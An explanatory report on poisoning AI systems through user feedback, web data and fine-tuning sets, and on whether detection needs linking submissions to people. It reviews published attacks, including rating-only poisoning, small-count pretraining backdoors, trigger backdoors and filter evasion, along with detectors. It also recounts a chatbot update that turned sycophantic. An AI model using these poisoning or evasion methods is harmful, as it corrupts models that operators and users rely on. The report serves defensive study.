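# Detecting data poisoning in a deployed system, and whether it requires linking submissions to people

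## Contributed data, deliberate poisoning and what counts as an identifier

Data poisoning is the deliberate submission of data meant to change what a system learns or reports. It can happen to any service that uses data from its users to shape how it works, such as a shop that ranks goods by star ratings or a mail provider that retrains its spam filter on the messages people mark as junk. The operator wants to find the false data and, usually, to stop the person sending it. Both tasks seem easier when the service knows which items came from the same source. But linking everything a person has sent creates a record of that person, which many services have promised not to keep. How much this promise weakens protection against poisoning depends on whether the service is trying to find false data or stop the sender, and on how much of its ability to link submissions it has given up.

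A *submission* is one item of data that a user sends, such as a rating, a vote, a conversation or a usage report. A *contributor* is the person or device behind one or more submissions.

### How a service learns from its users

When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, the system records the prompt *x*, the response *y* and the rating *f*. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation to show what an ordinary user controls. The user writes the prompt and picks the rating, but can influence the response only through the prompt. An attacker therefore has limited control, but doesn't need to break in. The paper calls this kind of malicious feedback "protocol-compliant", since the interface accepts every such record by design.

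The service collects these records, filters out what it considers junk, and trains on the rest. Often it first fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would rate a response, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses get higher predicted ratings. A simpler service skips these steps and just averages the stars or counts the votes. The service tests the new version, releases it to a small share of users, and then releases it to everyone. Users' ratings of the new version's answers become the data for the next round.

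*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one, so the team built a set of a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10% to give the reward model enough to learn from. A user who often gives hearts therefore has far more influence on training than their share of the conversations would suggest. The team did almost no filtering. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they gained little when they tried to screen out reactions that penalize the assistant for properly refusing a request. They left the adversarial examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to offset them.

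The loop can also run fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it as often as every five hours. At that pace, a defender has a few hours to find poison before release, and anything found later calls for a rollback.

### What counts as poison

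In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly as any adversarial attack during the training stage, which includes tampering with code or with the model itself. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define it in a way that is closer to the chatbot case, as deliberately injecting crafted samples into the training data to manipulate the model's behaviour.

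Whether a submission is poisoning depends on the submitter's intent, which the record does not contain. Suppose three people give a thumbs-down to the same answer about a vaccine. One hit the wrong button. Another sincerely thinks the answer is wrong, which is the kind of opinion the buttons exist to collect, however few people share it. The third wants the chatbot to stop giving that answer and is submitting a fortieth thumbs-down that afternoon. The service receives three records with the same content, so it cannot tell which is poison by inspecting any one of them. It can look for a pattern across many records, or it can ignore intent and check only whether the data makes the system worse.

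Those two approaches can give different answers, because honest data can also do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable response. The update had done well in tests before release and in a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished. The account mentions no attacker, so a detector that looked for malicious contributors would have had nothing to find. A filter that discards all unusual data makes the opposite mistake, because it removes contributions from sincere minorities along with those from poisoners.

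Attackers can also plant poison in the text and images that AI developers gather from the open web. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes two ways to do this. One attacker might buy expired domains that a published dataset still points to and change their content, in some cases for as little as $60. Another might edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the copy captures the edit before anyone reverts it. For such data, the guidance recommends cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed since it was listed, and snapshots taken in random order. The developer never had an account relationship with the attacker, so it has no link between submissions to keep or give up, whereas it does have one with ratings and votes.

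How visible the damage is also depends on the attacker's goal. NIST separates availability poisoning, which degrades the whole model, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which change its behaviour on a small set of chosen inputs. A backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who rates thousands of the chatbot's answers at random to make it worse at everything is attempting availability poisoning. Trying to make it recommend one brand of vitamin pills whenever a user asks about tiredness is a targeted attack.

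According to NIST, ordinary performance tests usually reveal availability attacks because the scores fall. Targeted attacks are much harder to defend against, partly because they may barely change the overall score. If five of the 10,000 questions in a test set concern tiredness, an attack that spoils the answers to all five lowers the score by 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice unless they already suspected an attack involving vitamin pills.

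### From a name to nothing at all

Suppose the vitamin seller sends 300 ratings, ten a day, all thumbs-up for answers that name the brand. The data that arrives with each rating determines what the service can infer from them.

A *linkable identifier* is any value that lets the service tell that two submissions came from the same contributor. One that does not name the contributor is a *pseudonym*, such as a random number that an app creates on installation. Two submissions are *unlinkable* when the service cannot tell whether they share a contributor. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper et al., 2013) distinguishes two threats to privacy: correlation (combining information about one individual) and identification (working out who that individual is). A service can correlate a great deal of information without identifying anyone.

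| What arrives with each rating | What the service can still compute | How the 300 ratings appear |
|---|---|---|
| Name or account | Full history per account, and comparison with billing or other outside records | One known account with 300 ratings |
| Lasting pseudonym | The same history, without the outside records | One nameless source with 300 ratings |
| Network address or device fingerprint | Rough groups, which may mix strangers together or split one person up | A few groups, probably with other people's ratings among them |
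| Pseudonym renewed each day | Totals and patterns per source within a day | Thirty sources with ten ratings each |
| Unlinkable token | How many valid tokens users have spent | 300 separate ratings, each from someone entitled to rate |
| Nothing | Totals, and patterns in content and timing | 300 separate ratings from anywhere |

Defenders lose little by replacing accounts with lasting pseudonyms, because they can still make every per-source count. The privacy gain is also smaller than it looks, because a pseudonym gathers detail about its holder over time. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *Anon Terminology v0.33*, rank pseudonyms by how widely their holders use them, from one that stands in for the person everywhere to one used for a single transaction. They warn that a pseudonym confined to one role can become a substitute for the holder's name if the role covers enough activities. They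 also observe that continued use of a pseudonym lets its holder build a reputation. The history that would earn an honest contributor some trust therefore also makes them easier to identify.

Network addresses are an awkward case because they aren't issued to serve as identifiers, yet the service can't avoid receiving them. They are also unreliable for identifying people. Giotsas and Fayed point out in *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address (the older, still common type) may now stand for hundreds or even thousands of people, because internet providers share addresses among customers. Blocking such an address blocks everyone who shares it. A device fingerprint is a set of details, such as browser version, screen size and installed fonts, that together single out one device. It can be more precise than an address, and the service can assemble one without telling the user.

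With renewed pseudonyms, the length of the *epoch*, the fixed period after which the old pseudonym lapses, determines how many ratings the service can link to one source. With a daily epoch, the service sees ten ratings for one brand from one source, which is odd but perhaps not proof of poisoning. With a monthly epoch it would have seen all 300, and with an hourly one it might see only a single rating at a time. Cooper and colleagues recommend periodic renewal because it limits what an observer can correlate, and that limit also applies to a service looking for poisoners.

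An unlinkable token is like a blank ballot paper. It proves that the holder had a right to contribute, but nothing on it connects it to the holder or to the holder's other tokens. Cryptographers call this kind of device an *anonymous credential*. The service can no longer group the ratings, but it can limit how many tokens each person gets. A limit of two a day would have cut the vitamin campaign from 300 ratings to 60.

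At the bottom of the table, where the service has no identifiers, it cannot always tell whether submissions came from one person or many. Write each submission as a pair (*x*, *c*), where *x* is now its whole content and *c* is its identifier. With identifiers, the service can count the submissions that share a given *c* or average their ratings. Without them, it can use only the contents and arrival times. Suppose one person sends 300 ratings in one month, and in another month 300 people send one each, with the same contents at the same times. The service receives identical input in both months, so no procedure it runs can distinguish them.

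Often some of it is still in the data, though. For example, the seller may reuse the same odd phrase in every prompt. Pfitzmann and Hansen say that even a pseudonym used for a single transaction, their strongest case, gives the greatest unlinkability only if nothing in the context or the pseudonym itself allows linking. *De-linking*, the removal of the identifier that ties a submission to an account, is therefore weaker than unlinkability, because it deletes *c* but leaves any linking information in *x*.

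### One attacker, many contributors

All of this assumes that the seller uses one account. If the seller opened fifty, that would be a *Sybil attack*, in which one attacker poses as many contributors. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which introduced the term to computer science, distinguishes an entity, the party at the far end of the connection, from an identity, which is how that party presents itself. A remote system deals only with identities. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, an attacker can always present several identities, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets.

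If a system makes every newcomer solve a computational puzzle, an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the system tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse one machine to create as many identities as it likes. A system that can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities can tolerate only about φ/*g* of bad entities when each controls *g* identities. For example, a rating system that can tolerate 10% bad accounts would reach that limit once about 0.5% of its users were attackers with twenty accounts each.

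A commercial chatbot has a central authority, the company that issues the accounts. How well the company can tell contributors apart depends on what it asks for at sign-up. An email address is so easy to get that an account opened with one is poor evidence of a distinct person. A phone number or payment card is harder to get, but it also tells the company more about the user. Two ratings from the same account very probably come from the same person, but two ratings from different accounts may as well. Even a service that stores every account name indefinitely therefore knows which account gave each rating but has to infer which person is behind each account.

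### Detection, attribution and exclusion

People often speak of "catching" a poisoner as if it were one act. It involves up to three, and they call for different information.

*Detection* is finding that data is poisoned. If thumbs-up ratings for answers that name one vitamin brand jump tenfold in a month, the service can notice the jump, set those ratings aside and retrain, without learning who sent them. *Attribution* is finding which of the submissions the service already holds share a source. The result may be only that 300 submissions came from pseudonym 4471. *Exclusion* is keeping that source from contributing again. The service must either recognise the source when it returns or grant the right to contribute so sparingly that a source that loses it cannot easily get it again.

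A service can manage one of these and fail at the others. It may throw out the vitamin ratings and receive 300 more next month from the same person. It may attribute every rating correctly and ban pseudonym 4471, but fail to exclude the seller, who returns under a new pseudonym. To prevent this, the service needs some assurance that one person cannot keep coming back as someone new. Requiring a legal name is one way to get that assurance, and perhaps not the only one.

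It is less clear whether detection requires linking submissions to each other. The jump in vitamin ratings might be an attack, or three hundred people might sincerely like the brand after a successful advertising campaign. If the service knew that the ratings came from one source, it could almost certainly tell which. Otherwise it has to judge from the ratings themselves, and how often that is enough is an open question. Which of the three jobs requires linking submissions, and which requires knowing who made them?

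## What attacks through ordinary contributions have achieved

How much a service needs to link submissions to people depends partly on how many false submissions an attack needs. If changing a chatbot took a million false ratings, the operator could see the attack in the daily totals without knowing where any rating came from. But a hundred false ratings barely change the totals, so if that many are enough, the operator has to look for subtler signs.

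### Changing a chatbot with ratings alone

Hillel and colleagues, at MIT, tested the weakest kind of attacker, a user who can only write prompts and rate the responses. Their attacker got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and gave it a thumbs-up when it did. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) mentions earlier attacks on ratings data in which poisoning as little as 1% of the data was enough, but those attackers could typically write the responses as well as the ratings.

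The team worked with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They simulated the attack rather than running it on a live service. They trained the model on a log of 2,000 rated responses, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. They then asked the model about the attacker's subject, both as a choice between a sound answer and a poisoned one and as an open question.

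| Attacker's aim | Poisoned option chosen, out of two | Poisoned answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Belief in an invented animal, with the DPO training method | 11% | 5% |

The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, as is usual with targeted attacks.

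The two-way choice makes the attack look more effective than it is, because it shows the model the false statement, which real users rarely do. On open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model kept giving its usual answers even when the team poisoned 40% of 5,000 records. Poisoned answers appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, and in only 16% of cases. When the team let the attacker write training records directly, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. Restricting users to prompts and ratings therefore protects the model a good deal.

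It did not protect the code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily to favour something it already does sometimes than to accept a new fact. If so, the vitamin seller's chances are probably closer to the code attacker's, since a chatbot already knows plenty of vitamin brands and only has to learn to prefer one.

The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each record it computes

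*r* = log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ],

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ is the same probability before training. A thumbs-up pushes *r* up and a thumbs-down pushes it down. Nothing in the formula refers to the sender, so forty ratings from one person count for as much as one rating each from forty people.

DPO learns from pairs of responses in which the user prefers one to the other. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for the two-way choice under DPO, but don't make clear whether this is the rate or the increase. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's figures of 51% and 65%. A service that shows users two responses side by side collects the kind of data DPO uses, and it may be harder to poison than one with thumbs buttons, though a single experiment on an invented animal is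 weak evidence for this.

The number of poisoned ratings matters most for a detector. In the financial news experiment, the team varied the numbers of poisoned and honest ratings separately. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no poisoned ratings. The team's explanation is that the poisoned ratings all push the model the same way, while the honest ones are nearly all about other subjects and do little to push it back.

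One person could collect 100 thumbs-up in roughly 150 to 210 conversations, because the two small models produced the attacker's statement in 68% and 47% of attempts. The experiment did not test ratios below one poisoned rating per hundred honest ones, so it is unclear whether 100 would still be enough at a company with millions of ratings.

### Whether more honest data dilutes the poison

The best evidence on much larger datasets comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough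 at every model size, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

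The figure of 250 does not apply to ratings. Someone who plants a web document chooses every word of it, about 1,680 tokens (words or fragments of words) on average in this experiment, and the model learns to reproduce those words. A rater only adds a single judgement to text that the model wrote. The backdoor was also easy to teach because the model had no established response to the trigger phrase, whereas a rating attacker has to change answers to ordinary questions. On the other hand, ratings enter near the end of training, while the effects of pretraining poison have to last through all later training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a related backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors survive the full process of making an assistant.

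Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the full process with a harder goal: an agent that runs a malicious command on the user's computer when its input contains a trigger. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, their largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 200 times as much poison, the rate averaged 10.5%, and it reached 92.7% when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

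Fine-tuning studies from 2026 disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned agents in 161 runs and found that the number decided whether a backdoor took hold. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. The attacker in that study trains and publishes the model, so the threshold is little evidence of what users could achieve. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share mattered, since 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

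The disagreement probably arises because Draganov and colleagues were spreading a general fondness for a target, with no trigger. In that case, clean examples of the same kind train the model against the fondness, so adding more should weaken the poison. With a trigger, clean examples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples that all contained the name Michael, to no effect. When they added 100,000 clean examples without the name, the model answered in German, the planted behaviour, on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. In their account, the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the behaviour goes with the name or with the task, and the clean examples show that it goes with the name. The attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison. In a similar experiment, 600 poisoned examples produced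 a strong effect, but 100 produced almost none.

The rating attack has no trigger phrase, but a narrow subject may have the same effect, because honest users seldom rate anything about it. If so, an obscure product is easier to attack than a popular one, where thousands of sincere ratings on the same question would counteract the false ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with ratings.

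Theory leaves room for both results. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many false comparisons an attacker needs to make a simplified learner adopt a chosen behaviour. If the service already holds *n* honest comparisons, the attacker needs at most

*K* (2*n* + λ),

where λ is a constant that keeps the learner's weights small and *K* depends on the target behaviour and on what the honest data already teach. The limit grows in proportion to the honest data, as it would if share were what counted. But it is only an upper limit, so a much smaller attack may also succeed. It also assumes an attacker who knows the existing data and can write whatever pair of responses the attack requires.

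### Attacks on services in use

The clearest public cases are old, and most are crude. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam", to teach its filter to let such mail through. Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part or whether any campaign succeeded.

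The same account describes a 2017 raid in which users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's average score in Apple's and Google's app stores. If each participant left only one rating, an operator with a complete record of who rated what would have found nothing odd about any of them. Because the attack consisted of many real people acting together, the operator would have had to detect it from the timing and direction of the ratings.

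Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case, though a poor example of poisoned training. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. In some of the worst posts, Tay was repeating what users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning.

Few incidents from 2025 and 2026 are public, and there seems to be no confirmed case from those years of anyone poisoning a deployed chatbot's training through its rating buttons. Researchers have shown, though, that rigged votes can shift Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a company that found such an attack would have little reason to announce it, and narrow attacks are easy to miss.

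Some of the conditions for such an attack already exist. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real chat log in which a user gets around a model's safety rules and then praises its answers. Training on that praise would reward the model for breaking the rules, whether or not the user intended this.

Ordinary businesses, and not just vandals, try to influence what chatbots recommend. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found, within 60 days, 50 distinct prompts that told AI assistants to remember particular companies or websites as trustworthy. The prompts were linked to 31 organisations in 14 industries. They alter what one person's assistant remembers but don't change the model that everyone shares.

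Other people target the text that developers collect from the web. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a protest movement that wants to spoil this text, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment sections as a way to add poisoned text to it.

### What the attacks leave behind

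Repetition is the easiest trace of an attack to spot. Nika and colleagues construct attacks in which every false comparison is identical, because repeating one well-chosen comparison works as well as any alternative against their simplified learner. A filter for duplicates would remove such an attack. But real attackers can vary their wording, apparently without weakening the attack. Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of wordings did as well as a single one on the two-way choice, and about 2.5 percentage points better on open questions.

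A shared target is harder to disguise. False ratings affect the model because they all push it in the same direction, so an attacker who scatters them over unrelated subjects wastes them. A hundred thumbs-up for an obscure vitamin brand might be most of the ratings the service has ever received about it, although an advertising campaign could produce a similar surge. The target can also be invisible in the text. Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer in German with poisoned examples that were just lists of numbers, but that attack requires control over the responses, which a rater does not have.

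Operators can detect attackers who submit too much too quickly by looking at the timing of submissions. The Gmail campaigns were big enough for Google to count them separately, but public cases probably overrepresent conspicuous attacks, because those are the ones operators notice. The vitamin seller's ten ratings a day would not cause a spike in submissions.

A hundred ratings from one account would be unusual. At the rate users of Meta's assistant gave hearts, someone would have to receive 100,000 messages before giving that many. An operator with lasting pseudonyms could find such an account by sorting accounts by how often they rate, but a service with unlinkable submissions could not. If the attacker spread the same hundred ratings over fifty accounts, each would give two, and the sorted list would look normal.

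## Finding poison in the submissions themselves

A service that cannot sort ratings by account can still read each prompt and response, see which button the user pressed and count how many ratings arrived each day. Several detectors need only this information. Some score every submission and discard those with the highest scores, while others search the whole pool for patterns. They have caught a great deal of poison in experiments, but most of it contained something odd, such as a nonsense word or a malicious link. The vitamin seller's ratings are harder to catch because each consists of an ordinary question, an answer the chatbot itself wrote and a thumbs-up.

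### Scoring submissions one at a time

The simplest score is distance from the norm. For text, defenders often use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words. For a text of *L* words it is

PPL = exp[ −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | earlier words) ],

where *p* is the model's probability for the word that actually came next. A nonsense trigger such as "cf" in the middle of a sentence raises the perplexity, so a filter that discards the highest scorers tends to remove it. Crude poison can fail even simpler checks. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoned documents that nobody had tried to disguise, and an off-the-shelf classifier rated all of them as low quality.

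A filter that discards the least predictable text can miss fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poison in the training data that people offer for improving a model's benchmark scores. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones on all three tasks. In a set of tweets, for instance, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned tweets and 233 for clean ones. A filter set to wrongly discard at most 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two. Discarding the most predictable text would have worked fairly well on those two, but the defender would have to know beforehand whether the poison was more or less predictable than clean text.

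Loss, the error a model makes on a training example, has the same weakness. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to refuse requests it should answer. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have. The proposed explanation is that the model already knew how to refuse, so the poisoned examples were easy to learn. The vitamin ratings should be easy to learn too, since the rated answers came from the service's own model.

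Many commonly used filters check the form of a text but not whether its content is correct. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested code from Poison Fountain, a protest service that feeds deliberately faulty material to the programs that collect training data. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. For another protest tool, which generates endless pages of text, adding a full stop to each paragraph raised the share that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

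A more powerful approach uses the model's own internal view of the data. A neural network converts each input *x* into a long list of numbers, its representation *R*(*x*), and inputs that the network treats alike have similar lists. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and then take all the examples that share a label. They subtract the average representation *R̄* from each one, which centres the data, and find the direction *v* along which the centred points vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the centre along that direction:

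τᵢ = [ (*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v* ]².

The method removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from scratch. It works because a backdoor trigger strongly predicts the label, so the network learns to amplify the trigger, which separates the poisoned examples as a group from the rest.

The team tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added either 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one class, and each picture had a small coloured mark as the trigger. In the main results, the filter missed at most 7 of the 500 and at most 57 of the 250, and often missed none. After retraining, the mark had almost no effect.

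The defender has to guess an upper limit ε on the share of poison, and the method removes 1.5 times that share. To remove 250 poisoned pictures it therefore discards at least 125 good ones. It also works less well as poison becomes rarer. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / ε,

where σ² is a ceiling on the variance within each group in any direction. At 5% poison, the averages must lie about 11σ apart. At 250 poisoned submissions in a million, the figure is about 155σ. The method may succeed at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but a tiny group has to lie very far out before it dominates the variation in the data.

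The direction of greatest variation in a million chatbot ratings might well be language or subject, and the highest-scoring ratings could then come from people asking about tax law in Finnish. Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class of pets, and their method still removed every poisoned picture from it. But two large groups are a much easier case than the thousands of small ones among a chatbot's users.

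Newer detectors do better under particular conditions. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the change that each example would make to the last layer of a language model during training. This change is a matrix, and its singular values measure how much of it lies along each of its main directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and computes a normalised entropy:

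*H* = −(1 / log 16) Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ.

*H* is near 0 when the change lies almost entirely along one direction and 1 when it is spread evenly over all sixteen. Poisoned examples score high, perhaps because they train the model on the ordinary task and the backdoor at once. The method found every poisoned example in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and still did when the share of poison ranged from 1% to 90%. It also worked against an attacker who knew the method and padded the poison with ordinary text. But all of these attacks planted the same output, an invitation to click on a malicious link, so it is unknown whether the method would detect poison that plants a preference for one vitamin brand.

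*TraceGuard* (2026) reports similar success on pictures with captions. It found at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned collections, while three rival filters found between 7% and 47% on average. A defender can check a picture against its caption, but a short conversation with a thumbs-up has no comparable pair to check.

### Measuring harm instead of oddness

A defender can also ignore how a submission looks and estimate what it does to the model. Influence functions do this without retraining. If *f* is some output of the trained model, such as the log-probability of recommending a certain brand, then the effect on *f* of giving example *x*ᵢ slightly more weight in training is roughly

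−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, θ).

θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* for the loss and ∇ for the slope with respect to θ. *H* is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses an approximation that needs less computation to find and suppress the examples that make models with billions of parameters produce toxic text.

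Influence functions are better suited to investigating a suspected problem than to routine monitoring, because the operator has to think of asking about a specific topic, such as vitamins. Once someone notices that the chatbot keeps recommending one vitamin brand, the operator can rank all the ratings by how much they contributed to those recommendations.

Testing on trusted data has the same limitation. The operator trains one copy of the model with a batch of submissions and another without it, then rejects the batch if it lowers accuracy on a test set that users cannot change. This catches broad sabotage, and would also catch honest data that does harm if the test measures that harm. An attack on five questions out of 10,000 would get through, as would a batch that improves accuracy on all the questions it doesn't target.

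### Asking a language model to review the data

A language model can read every submission and flag the suspicious ones. Draganov and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1-mini. Their own attack covertly trains models to favor targets such as the United Kingdom. GPT-5.1-mini first read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then flagged whatever matched them. It caught every example of a simpler attack that used a nonsense trigger word, but it also flagged 6% of the other examples. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poison from the covert attack, even after the team told it the target and explained exactly how the attack worked.

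The experiment set harsher conditions than most defenders would face. The team had already used the reviewing model to filter the poison, discarding any example in which it detected a trace of the target, and the main datasets were entirely poisoned. Spectral signatures and clustering also failed on these datasets, but those methods look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, which these datasets lacked. The filtering is the more realistic of the two conditions. A content filter uses only the content, which the attacker also has, so anyone who can guess which model does the reviewing can test poison against it in advance. However, the attack requires control over the responses, so someone who can only rate them could not copy it.

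### Patterns across the pool

One thumbs-up for a vitamin brand is not suspicious, but three hundred may stand out. The crudest way to find them is to search for near-duplicates. The service breaks two texts into short overlapping runs of words, giving sets *A* and *B*, and divides the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs in either, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. Copied prompts score close to 1. An attacker can defeat this search by rewording, so defenders also use a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and look for unexpectedly dense clusters of submissions.

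Defenders can also count words or claims and compare the counts with a reference. Draganov and colleagues compared word frequencies in a suspect dataset with those in an ordinary one, and removed every example with the nonsense trigger and nothing else. When they tried the method against the hidden fondness, it mostly picked up irrelevant differences such as code formatting. The method can find only attacks that make some word or claim more common, though a campaign for a named brand usually does.

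Honest submissions also form clusters. Zhao and colleagues ran two clustering detectors, CUBE and GraCeFul, on four datasets that contained no poison. On average, CUBE discarded 27% of the examples and GraCeFul 21%, and GraCeFul discarded nearly half of one dataset. A dense cluster is a reason to look more closely, but a service that deletes every dense cluster will delete many honest submissions.

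The remaining pattern is a jump in volume. If ratings of a brand arrive independently at an average of λ a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of √λ and usually stays within a few standard deviations of the average. For a brand that normally gets two ratings a day, the seller's ten extra ratings are about seven standard deviations above the average and easy to spot. For a brand that gets 400 a day, they are only half a standard deviation, which is ordinary variation. Over a month, the 300 extra ratings would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average monthly total. That might look suspicious, but real ratings also arrive in bursts whenever a product is in the news.

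In a California case, a jump in submissions was not enough to show whether they were genuine. Canary Media reports that the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 public comments against proposed clean-heat rules, which its spokesperson called an unusually high number. The agency's board then rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. According to Government Technology, the agency's cybersecurity team had contacted a small number of the supposed senders to ask whether they had sent the comments. Five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. The agency considered this too little to draw a conclusion. It had noticed the unusual volume without any information about individuals, but it needed names and addresses to check whether the comments were genuine, and even with those it could not tell.

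Most of these methods need only the submissions' content, though content can itself be revealing. Counting volume requires some record of time, but the date is enough for a daily total and reveals little about anyone. Exact times are riskier, because a service that also logs account activity to the second could match a rating to the person who was active at that moment. Services sometimes add network addresses, which are rough identifiers, to catch floods from a single machine. Searching for clusters requires software that can read people's conversations, but employees don't have to read them, since systems such as Anthropic's Clio can summarise groups of them. Noise added on the user's device would make the clusters harder to find.

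### A test on contributed conversations

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports the published test that most resembles a service that trains on users' conversations. The attacker in this test wants to steal other users' contributions. Each poisoned example pairs a request such as "Please provide a question about" a certain topic in mathematics with a suitable question, and nothing in it is false, harmful or badly written. A model that trains on these examples learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including those that other users wrote. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model.

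To test filters, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. They ran three anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, each of which flagged the 2% of examples it ranked as most unusual. They also used a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example.

They measured success by F1, which combines two simpler figures. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

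F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It equals 1 for a perfect detector and is low if either figure is low, so a detector cannot get a good score by flagging everything or only one obvious case.

| F1 score | Instruction only | Response only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

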